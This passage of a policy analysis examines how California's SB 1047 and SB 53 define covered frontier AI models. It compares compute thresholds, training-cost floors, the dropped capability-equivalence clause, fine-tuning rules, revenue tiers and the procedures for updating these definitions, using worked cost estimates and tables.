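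The format of the numbers matters even more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, gives the peak speed of a cluster of 100,000 H100s as 198 × 10^18 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers. A 16-bit run of 10^26 operations therefore takes twice as many chip-hours as an 8-bit run and costs $139 million at Clark's price. The bill counted operations in every format equally. Two developers could have trained models with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on identical chips, and the bill might have covered only the one that used 16-bit numbers.

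### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Mowshowitz expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million during 2024 and to keep falling, partly because Clark thought Nvidia's next generation of chips would be much cheaper to use. But SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen 40 percent from its low in October 2025. An increase that large would lower the number of operations needed to reach the $100 million floor from 1.4 × 10^26 to 10^26.

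By October 2026 the answer also depended on how one measured the price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October figures. An index of completed rentals, which gives more weight to larger deals, stood at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. The table applies Clark's method to both, assuming that a 3 percent rise in consumer prices had lifted the floor to $103 million by then.

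| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations, 8-bit | Coverage starts at | Cost of 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Coverage starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (Clark's assumption, March 2024) | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $95 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | $190 million | 10^26 |
| $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $123 million | 10^26 | $245 million | 10^26 |

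An 8-bit run would cost more than $100 million at one of the two October prices and less at the other. The bill required only a reasonable assessment of the cost, so a developer just above 10^26 operations would presumably have used the lower price. It would have had a good argument for doing so, since that price came from completed rentals, which show what customers actually pay, and large customers rarely pay the advertised rate.

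H100s were no longer the newest chips by 2026, and the bill did not specify whether "average market prices" meant the average for all chips or for the type the developer used. If a newer chip does twice the work of an H100 for one and a half times the rent, it cuts the cost of 10^26 operations by a quarter. At the price of completed rentals, that would bring an 8-bit run down to $71 million and raise the minimum to more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations. An average that included older chips would have kept the minimum lower.

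The phrase "cloud compute" at least ruled out using token prices, which AI companies charge for access to finished models. Only chip rents reflect what a developer pays for training, and Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that token prices and chip rents had moved in opposite directions during the year.

Prices could also change during a training run that lasted several months. The June text called for prices "at the time of training", which left the exact date open. The California Legislature's final text set the date at the start of training, so later changes in the market would not affect the result. That would have helped in the autumn of 2026, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of chips weeks after the October figures.

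All these uncertainties affect only training runs between 10^26 and roughly 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The two likely reference models for 2024 probably cost more than the $100 million floor. Running xAI's cluster for the 29 days it would have needed to reach 10^26 operations would have cost $139 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The smallest and shortest run that fits Epoch AI's hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 would have cost about $173 million.

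### How the drift reversed

The capability-equivalence clause would have extended the bill to ever cheaper models. The June definition instead left out any model that cost less than $100 million to train. Because the best model that $100 million can buy improves every year, this definition would have exempted increasingly capable models.

The table compares the two rules, using the same low-end estimates as before: each year, efficiency triples and a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations. It starts from a cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations in 2024 and ignores inflation. To compare models from different years, it measures each one's strength by the number of operations that would have produced an equally good model in 2024.

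| Year | Largest run outside the June definition | Strength of that model in 2024 operations | Strength if 10^26 were the only test | Strength under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^28 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

By 2028, the strongest model not covered by the bill would be about 230 times stronger by this measure than in 2024. Better methods account for a factor of 81 and falling computing prices for a factor of less than 3. A threshold of 10^26 operations alone would have had most of the same weakness, so deleting the clause mattered much more than adding the price floor.

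Mowshowitz also blamed the price condition, writing that the "AND" made his heart sink and that the 10^26 requirement was now effectively dead, leaving only the $100 million. This overstates the role of the price, at least for the first few years. But he was right that a law that had been growing stricter would now grow weaker, first because computing was getting cheaper and then because each operation achieved more. MultiState describes supporters of regulation who had the same worry about the bill's "longevity".

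He also conceded that the change might not matter much, because he had "no doubt" that developers would soon train the biggest models with far more computing than $100 million could buy. A company that spent just under $100 million in 2026 would then be well behind the leaders and could have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway, so staying outside the bill would save it only some paperwork.

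The second half of this argument depended on a leading developer having cleared a stronger model, and the Assembly removed the exemption two weeks later. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, is an exception to the first half. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, OpenAI trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the June definition would not have covered it.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that 10^26 operations might one day cost less than $100 million while models of that size proved capable of causing critical harms. Legislators might then have to change the dollar figure themselves, the staff wrote. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but lowering it would have had no effect on models that cost less than $100 million.

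### Why supporters preferred a budget to a forecast

A dollar figure was much easier to apply than the clause. Under the June definition, the developer in the earlier example, planning a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in July 2025, didn't need to forecast benchmark scores. It needed only the number of operations, which was a fifth of the threshold. The cost was also well below $100 million. With 8-bit numbers, the run would take about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour, and with 16-bit numbers it would cost about twice as much.

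Operators of computing clusters would also have benefited, because they knew the going rate and how many chip-hours each customer bought, but usually could not see the customer's methods or data.

The figure was also easy to explain to people outside the field. When the Assembly passed the bill in August, Fortune (2024) reported Wiener's defense that the bill would impose duties only on companies spending more than $100 million on training a model, or $10 million on adapting one, which would exempt most smaller startups. The staff of the Assembly's privacy committee also cited the price first as evidence that the bill was not onerous. Mowshowitz disliked the amendment but wrote that nobody could now honestly claim the bill would affect academics or small businesses, and that he had little sympathy for a company that could spend $100 million on one model but not follow ordinary safety rules.

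Some opponents in the venture capital industry still argued that the floor meant little because even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. That was hard to reconcile with Clark's view in March 2024 that very few American companies had spent that much on a single large run. He thought many companies, including the French startup Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. The opponents may have been thinking of a startup's total training costs. The bill applied the floor to each model separately, so a company could have spent $300 million on ten equally expensive models without any of them reaching it.

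Adjusting the floor for inflation protected small companies a little more, but consumer prices were the wrong index for keeping the bill's reach stable. They tend to rise while the price of a computing operation tends to fall, and both changes raise the number of operations needed for coverage. If consumer prices rise 3 percent a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations each year, that number grows by about 34 percent a year.

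### Who was responsible for a fine-tuned model

The price condition covered new models. A separate series of amendments dealt with fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on new data. Before June, every modified copy counted as a derivative model, and the original developer stayed responsible for it no matter how much someone else had changed it. This especially worried developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter.

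The 5 June text ended that responsibility once another developer had fine-tuned the model with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. Mowshowitz had suggested a similar rule and called this one a big improvement. He reasoned that below 25 percent, the original developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences. The original developer also had to give others enough information to calculate the threshold.

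After about two weeks, the privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations. Any version of a covered model fine-tuned with at least that much compute was itself a covered model. The two rules give the same result for an original trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, ten times the numerical threshold, the old rule would have shifted responsibility at 2.5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning, while the new one shifted it at 3 × 10^25, or 3 percent of the original compute.

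Even so, the committee's staff doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much additional training. They cited leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. They compared this with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training. A small change in behavior is not necessarily dangerous, and teaching a model new skills probably takes much more data, but a small amount of training may be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The original developer would have remained responsible for that version.

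The last change, in August, set a minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no government agency could change this figure, so smaller fine-tuning runs would never create duties under the bill. A developer also had to reach the threshold through its own fine-tuning. If it downloaded an open model that others had already fine-tuned by some unknown amount, their work did not count.

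The new minimum had no immediate effect, because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about $21 million at Clark's H100 price. It would have mattered only if the cost of 10^26 operations had fallen below $33 million or the state had lowered the operations threshold. It was meant to reassure open-source developers by giving them a promise about the future, which they had asked for.

The amendment also left a gap in the final text. The new cost wording appears in the definitions of both a covered model and a derivative. Read literally, the text made a fine-tuned copy a derivative only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 would then have been neither a covered model nor a derivative, and the original developer could have argued that it had no duty to prevent harm from it. Legislators surely did not intend this, since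 most fine-tuning is cheap. A court could have avoided the result by reading the cost as a description of the upper limit rather than as a further condition.

### Newsom's objection to cost and size

Startups had complained that SB 1047 covered too many developers. Governor Newsom (2024), by contrast, objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so, and asked whether a threshold should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks.

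Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a state law might be justified without action by Congress. But he wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and that kept pace with it.

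The capability-equivalence clause would have answered part of the first objection by extending the bill beyond expensive models to cheap but strong ones such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both of which the final bill left out. Wiener had removed the clause to satisfy critics who feared for small developers, and the governor then faulted the bill for overlooking small models.

The clause would have made no difference for specialized models, such as a small one that designs proteins, because it measured general performance. The final bill also covered such models only if they were enormous. A lower threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in President Biden's executive order, would have addressed the protein-design model more directly.

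The clause would not have tied the bill to actual risk either, because models with equal benchmark scores can differ in how dangerous they are. SB 1047 left danger to be assessed through the tests and safety protocols it required of developers of covered models. Newsom did not explain in his message how a state could identify the dangerous models without an initial filter to decide which ones to test.

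The objection about use would also have remained, because the clause, like the rest of the definition, applied to models and not to how people used them. Mowshowitz rejected this part of the message altogether. He argued on his blog, thezvi, that if developers build powerful systems unsafely, the state cannot enforce later restrictions on how people use them, let alone on the systems themselves. His argument is convincing for a model that anyone can download and for the mass-casualty harms the bill targeted. It is weaker for a model that a hospital or bank runs under license, because regulators can inspect how the institution uses it.

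The clause would have only partly kept pace with technology. It would have adjusted to better training methods without a new vote, which the final definition could not do. But its standard stayed at the 2024 level, which dozens of ordinary models had passed by 2026. Newsom worried about strict standards for basic functions and about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, and the clause would have given him more reason to worry about both. He had already warned against overregulating AI in a speech shortly before the June amendments, as MultiState noted, so restoring the clause would probably not have won his signature.

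## What SB 53 counts as a frontier model

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53.

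SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It keeps SB 1047's compute threshold but has neither a capability-equivalence clause nor a minimum training cost. A developer's revenue determines how heavy its duties are.

### What the working group advised

The group compared four kinds of threshold.

| What the threshold measures | Example | In its favor | Against it |
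|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Can spare small companies | Misses small companies with powerful models and includes large ones that are only trying out AI |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training, by fairly well-established methods | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updating as training becomes more efficient |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Closely related to the danger | Known only after training, and experts have not settled which tests to trust |
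| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Shows how many people a failure could affect | Known only after release, and developers of open models may never know it |

The group also asked how early a developer can determine the figure for any threshold, how easy the figure is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The group did not discuss the capability-equivalence clause in its chapter on thresholds, but the clause would have done badly on the first two points because it relied on forecasts of performance on benchmarks that nobody had chosen.

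On the third point, the clause had one advantage over a count of operations, because anyone with access to a released model can run benchmarks on it, while only the developer and its cloud provider can see how much compute went into training. Before release, though, only the developer would have judged whether the clause applied. The group warned against such arrangements, citing earlier AI rules in New York that may have had little effect because companies decided for themselves whether they were covered.

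The group recommended starting from a law's purpose. To protect startups, legislators could exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To prevent misuse, they could classify developers by their models' results on tests of the relevant capabilities. The group advised against using training compute alone and thought it might work best as an easy first filter to find developers that need a closer look. But it preferred compute to other measures of the resources used in training, such as dollars spent or the size of the training data, because those are harder to compare between developers.

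The group cited the EU's AI Act as an example of combining measures. The EU regulator can consider benchmark results, the number of users and other criteria as well as the number of operations. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model that falls below the numerical thresholds. European regulators can therefore cover an efficient model because of its capabilities, as the 2024 clause would have done, without requiring the developer to forecast its own benchmark scores.

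The group had published a draft in March and received more than 60 responses. Every respondent who commented on compute thresholds acknowledged that they had significant flaws, though some still considered them necessary. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a response from the legal research institute LawAI, listed three developments that could make the thresholds obsolete: more efficient training, distillation, and models that use more computation to answer each question. In its final report, the group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone.

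### How the definition changed during 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists seven amended texts between 27 February and 5 September. The early bill was much smaller. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and included plans for a public computing cluster. According to an analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the 27 March text defined a "developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model with computing power costing at least $100 million. The analysis mentions no minimum number of operations.

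By 8 July, Wiener had added the safety and transparency duties and replaced the cost test with the threshold of 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that similar proposals, such as New York's RAISE Act, still had a dollar threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) did not explain the change in its July analysis. One likely reason is that the working group had written three weeks earlier that monetary cost is hard to compare between developers.

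| Text | Training test | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Compute costing at least $100 million | None |
| 8 July | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| 17 July | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million a year, for any duties |
| 5 September and signed law | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties |

The Assembly committee added the revenue test in its July amendments. Its staff quoted the working group's advice to use compute only as a first filter and presented the revenue test as the response to that advice. They took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal Anthropic published on 7 July.

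Adding a revenue test to the compute test followed the group's advice only in part. The group wanted a closer look at developers that met a compute threshold, but a company's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its models are. The group had also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Its other objection to such measures was that they could cover large companies merely experimenting with AI, but the compute test excludes those companies. The group did suggest revenue as one of the measures to use if the aim is to spare startups.

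In September, Wiener's amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and changed its effect. A company below the July threshold would have had no duties as a developer. Under the signed law, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each such model on release, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The September *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* explains that the two levels are meant to put stricter duties on companies with more resources while keeping a minimum for the rest.

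The revenue of affiliated companies is included, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as a large frontier developer. Investment is not included, so a startup that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue has only the basic duties, however strong its models are.

SB 53's revenue test partly replaces the $100 million floor on training cost in SB 1047, the 2024 bill. If computing prices keep falling, smaller companies will be able to train frontier models for well under that amount. SB 53 will still cover these companies, though without the heavier duties, whereas SB 1047 would have exempted them altogether.

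### A narrower law for leading companies

The California Assembly's September analysis lists another change, which excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Under the July draft, once a company had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, the duties also applied to its other foundation models, although it could exclude some by explaining why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The signed law applies the duties only to models that themselves exceed the threshold.

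Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but OpenAI had probably used more than that for GPT-4.5. If so, the July draft would have covered GPT-5 because OpenAI made it. Under the signed law, a model with GPT-5's estimated compute is not a frontier model. The July rule would therefore have covered some of the same models as the capability-equivalence clause, but only those from companies that had also trained a larger model.

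The signed law has no capability-equivalence test, and neither did any of the drafts that the committees analyzed in April, July and September. The July draft came closest by letting the Attorney General rewrite the definition of a large developer, which the committee's staff said could include thresholds based on capabilities. The Attorney General still could not have added developers far behind the frontier without a new law, whereas the 2024 clause would have covered a growing number of them.

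Legislators knew that SB 53 left out some models that could become dangerous. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the signed law in an online archive of AI policy, includes a finding that models developed by smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. The Legislature added that it might then need to pass another law.

### How the signed law adds up compute

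To find out whether a model is a frontier model, a developer has to take four steps:

1. Check that it is a foundation model, which means that the developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
2. Count the operations in the original training run.
3. Add the operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".
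4. Compare the total with 10^26.

The first step probably excludes even a very large model of protein sequences, which SB 1047's numerical test would have covered. The July committee analysis mistakenly describes the number in the last step as operations per second.

The third step settles, for California, the disagreement over whether to count work done after the main training run. Such work was once a tiny share of the total, but reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and its developer trains it to favor the better ones, can now make that share much larger. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, also reads the threshold as including all of these later stages.

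Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. It then fine-tunes the model on 100 billion tokens and uses reinforcement learning on 5 trillion tokens that the model produces. After releasing the model, the developer trains an updated version on 2 trillion tokens of new text. Reinforcement learning takes about eight operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six, because producing each token takes two more.

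| Stage | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) | 7.5 × 10^25 | 7.50 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^11 | 3 × 10^23 | 7.53 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) | 2 × 10^25 | 9.53 × 10^25 |
| Update after release | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) | 6 × 10^24 | 1.013 × 10^26 |

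The original training run reaches three-quarters of the threshold, and the model is still below it at its first release. The update makes it a frontier model, so the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the new version.

The developer's status may change earlier. A frontier developer is someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and the definition counts the compute the developer "intends to use". If the company planned the update from the start, it was arguably a frontier developer from the first day of training. If it decided on the update only after release, it became one when the additional training began.

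The result also depends on whether "computing for" reinforcement learning includes the operations used to produce the answers. The phrase most naturally includes them, since the method cannot work without them. A developer that counted only the learning would use six operations per token instead of eight and arrive at 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The law does not specify which count to use, and the choice could determine whether models that undergo a lot of reinforcement learning are covered.

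### When one company builds on another's model

The threshold is harder to apply when one company further trains another company's open model. Suppose the first company uses 8 × 10^25 operations and the second uses 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 appears to make the finished model a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so. On this reading, nobody has any duties for the model.

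The state could argue that the counting rule adds the first company's training run to the second company's total. Anyone who made a small change to an open model above 10^26 operations would then become a frontier developer, which would be an odd result. The narrower reading fits the wording better and protects people who adapt open models. It is also more lenient than SB 1047's final text, under which a large enough fine-tuning run would have created a new covered model.

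### What a count of training operations leaves out

SB 53 does not cover an efficient model below the threshold, even if it matches or beats frontier models from earlier years. The 2024 clause would have covered Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, but SB 53 only encourages developers to report safety incidents involving such models. This is the clearest drawback of dropping the clause, and it grows as training becomes more efficient.

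A small model trained on a larger one's outputs also falls outside the definition. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model in the example produces a trillion tokens of text, and the developer uses them to train a new model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^23 operations. Producing the text takes another 10^24, and the law does not specify whether those count. Even if they do, the total is only about 1 percent of the threshold. It could reach the threshold only by including the operations used to train the larger model, which count toward that model instead.

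The answer could change if the developer made the small model by removing parts of the large one and retraining what was left. The small model would then arguably be a modification of "a preceding foundation model", and all of the large model's training compute would count toward its total. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore have different legal status because they were made differently.

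New York's RAISE Act at first differed from SB 53. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A March 2026 amendment removed that provision (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)).

Computation at the time of use does not count either, because it is not part of training. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer before answering. With 500 billion parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^15 operations and a 100,000-token answer about 10^17. A billion of the longer answers would take 10^26 operations, which equals the threshold, without counting toward it. The example model could therefore become considerably more capable after its first release and stay outside the law, as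 long as its developer did not train it further.

The working group had identified this shift toward computation at the time of use as a growing weakness of compute thresholds. The 2024 clause might have handled it better because it compared expected benchmark performance. But it did not specify how long a model could work on each question, so a developer could have forecast different results by assuming different amounts of time.

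### Capability thresholds that developers set themselves

SB 53 does require large frontier developers to use capability thresholds, but for a different purpose. Their safety frameworks must describe how they define and assess the thresholds they use to tell whether a frontier model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, carries out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

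Companies already used such thresholds. The Assembly committee's July analysis quotes Google as saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI as saying that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The committee's staff thought publishing the thresholds would let outside experts test models against them and check the companies' reports.

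These thresholds do not affect coverage. If a large frontier developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and finds that it passes the company's own threshold for biological weapons, the model is still not a frontier model, and the law does not require the company to apply its framework to it. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is covered even if it falls below every threshold the company has set, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the limited duty exemption.

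The developer also chooses where to set the thresholds. A large frontier developer must comply with its published framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could set its thresholds so high that its models never reach them, and the main check on this would be criticism from people who read the framework. The July amendments would have required a developer to notify the Attorney General the first time a model crossed certain thresholds, but under the signed law, crossing a threshold is not in itself an incident that a developer must report.

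## Who may update the definitions, and how

A statutory threshold stays the same until someone changes it. The capability-equivalence clause was an exception because it adjusted automatically as training methods improved. After Wiener removed it, California needed another way to keep its definitions current.

The experts who advised Newsom after the veto wrote in their March 2025 draft, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, that thresholds should be "flexible and readily updated". LawAI agreed, and expected that both a threshold's number and the criteria surrounding it would need updating. Each bill assigned the updating to a different body.

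| Text | Who acts | What they may change | What the definition should cover | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February to May 2024 | Nobody | Nothing, since the clause adjusts itself | Models at or above the 2024 level | Coverage keeps growing |
| SB 1047, final text | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Two compute thresholds | Models that pose a significant risk of critical harm | 10^26 operations stays |
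| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney General | The definition of a "large developer" | Well-resourced developers at the frontier | The definition in the bill stays |
| SB 53, signed law | Department of Technology recommends, Legislature decides | Three definitions | The frontier, with heavier duties for well-resourced developers | 10^26 operations and $500 million stay |

### Regulations under SB 1047

The June 2024 amendments that removed the limited duty exemption also created the power to update SB 1047's definition. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis that proposed the amendments, proposed giving this power to the Frontier Model Division, supervised by a five-member board. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had no such division and instead required the Government Operations Agency, which oversees several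 state departments, to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations before they took effect.

The agency could change two compute thresholds, one for when a new model counted as a covered model and one for when a fine-tuned version did. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, noted that the agency could not change the $100 million floor. The floor limited the agency's power to widen the bill's coverage but not its power to narrow it. Raising the threshold for new models to 3 × 10^26 operations would have removed every model below that number from the bill. Lowering it to 10^25 would still have left out 8-bit training runs below about 1.1 × 10^26, because they would have cost less than $100 million at the price of completed chip rentals in October 2026.

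The agency also could not have restored the capability-equivalence clause, because the bill let it set only quantities of computing power. A cheap model would have stayed outside the definition however well it performed.

Between June and August, legislators changed the standard the agency had to apply. The June version directed regulators to cover the models that "pose the greatest risk" of enabling critical harms, while the final text referred to models that pose a "significant risk". Some models always pose the greatest risk, even if all of them are safe, so the June standard would have supported a threshold that rose with the leading models. Under the final standard, the agency could have justified covering a growing number of models if they were all dangerous, or hardly any if tests showed they were harmless.

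The agency had to consider similar federal thresholds, comments from academics, industry and others, and the amount of compute used to train covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. The last factor would have been hard to use for lowering the threshold, because a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was not a covered model. This factor therefore did not require the agency to consider such a model, although the agency was free to do so.

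The Board was meant to bring in outside expertise. The Governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed two more. No member could have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated. The Governor also appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency, and so would have chosen both the official who proposed each update and most of the members who voted on it.

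If the agency had missed its deadline or the Board had rejected its first proposal, the threshold of 10^26 operations would have remained in force until a regulation replaced it. Developers would always have had a definition, but nothing would have forced the agency to change an outdated one.

### The Attorney General's power in SB 53

SB 53 apparently had no procedure for updating its definitions until Wiener added one in the July 2025 amendments, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 16 July hearing, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation each year from 2027. As in SB 1047, the existing definition stayed in force until a regulation replaced it.

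This power was broader than the one in SB 1047 because it was not limited to compute thresholds, but it extended only to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal for managing it.

The September text no longer gave the Attorney General this power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists its removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the higher revenue threshold and the loss of mandatory audits, but the staff did not explain the concerns about this power. One reasonable objection is that the same official would have decided who had duties and sought penalties from those who neglected them, since only the Attorney General could seek civil penalties under the bill.

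Legislators were willing to delegate some decisions to an agency, but not the decision about which developers the law covers. The signed law lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt binding regulations that designate federal incident-reporting rules developers can follow instead of California's.

The signed law also dropped the duty to warn the Legislature about smaller developers. It contains only a finding that such developers may become dangerous, and it makes no official responsible for noticing when they do.

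### What the Department of Technology must do

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must then send the Legislature a report recommending whether and how to change them. In preparing its recommendations, the Department has to take account of:

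- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations
- comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them
- how complicated it is to determine who is covered
- whether people other than the developer can check the answer

The July draft gave the Attorney General nearly the same list. The signed law adds that the Department must align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. If Congress adopted its own definition of a frontier model, the Department would usually have to recommend it.

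The Department cannot change any of the definitions itself. The Legislature must adopt any update, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out, so BCLP's claim that the yearly review ensures the regulation "stays current" is too strong. However, the Department may recommend much broader changes than the Government Operations Agency could have made under SB 1047. It could propose a capability test, a different revenue threshold or a definition that uses no compute figure.

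SB 1047's regulations were supposed to cover dangerous models, whereas the law requires the Department to aim for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A model can be dangerous without being at the frontier, and the most advanced model of the year may be safe.

This makes it hard to predict whether the Department should recommend a higher or lower number. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, growth of nearly 90 percent a year. Many of the 200 will come from the same few companies, but most will probably be well behind the best models of their day, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

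Efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that more capable and riskier models may take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and presents the Department's yearly report as the law's response. It cites DeepSeek's models as an example of risky models below the threshold. Federal testers found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. Under the law's wording, however, the Department could not recommend covering them because of their risk alone, since they would also have to be at the frontier.

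OpenAI's former flagship GPT-5 was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover it, but would also cover many models far behind the frontier. Raising the threshold to 5 × 10^26 would exclude most of those weaker models, but also GPT-5. Since no single number of operations can include GPT-5 and exclude the weaker models, the Department would need to add some measure of performance to do what the law asks.

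Inflation will also lower SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold in real terms if nobody updates it. SB 1047 adjusted its dollar floor for inflation, but SB 53 has no such adjustment. If prices rise 3 percent a year, the threshold will be worth about $430 million in 2025 dollars by 2030, so the heavier duties will apply to somewhat smaller companies.

### The old clause judged by the new criteria

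The Department could in principle recommend a capability-equivalence clause like the one from 2024. The table compares that clause with the current threshold on the criteria that concern the definition.

| Criterion | Capability-equivalence clause | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Similar thresholds elsewhere | None in federal law in 2024, though the EU has a related test | Same number as President Biden's rescinded order and ten times the EU's |
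| Known in advance | Only for models far above or below the 2024 level | Usually, unless the developer later decides on more training |
| Simple to determine | No, since the developer must choose benchmarks and forecast scores | Mostly, apart from doubts about what to count |
| Outsiders can check it | Partly, by testing the model after release | Poorly, since developers need not publish the figure |

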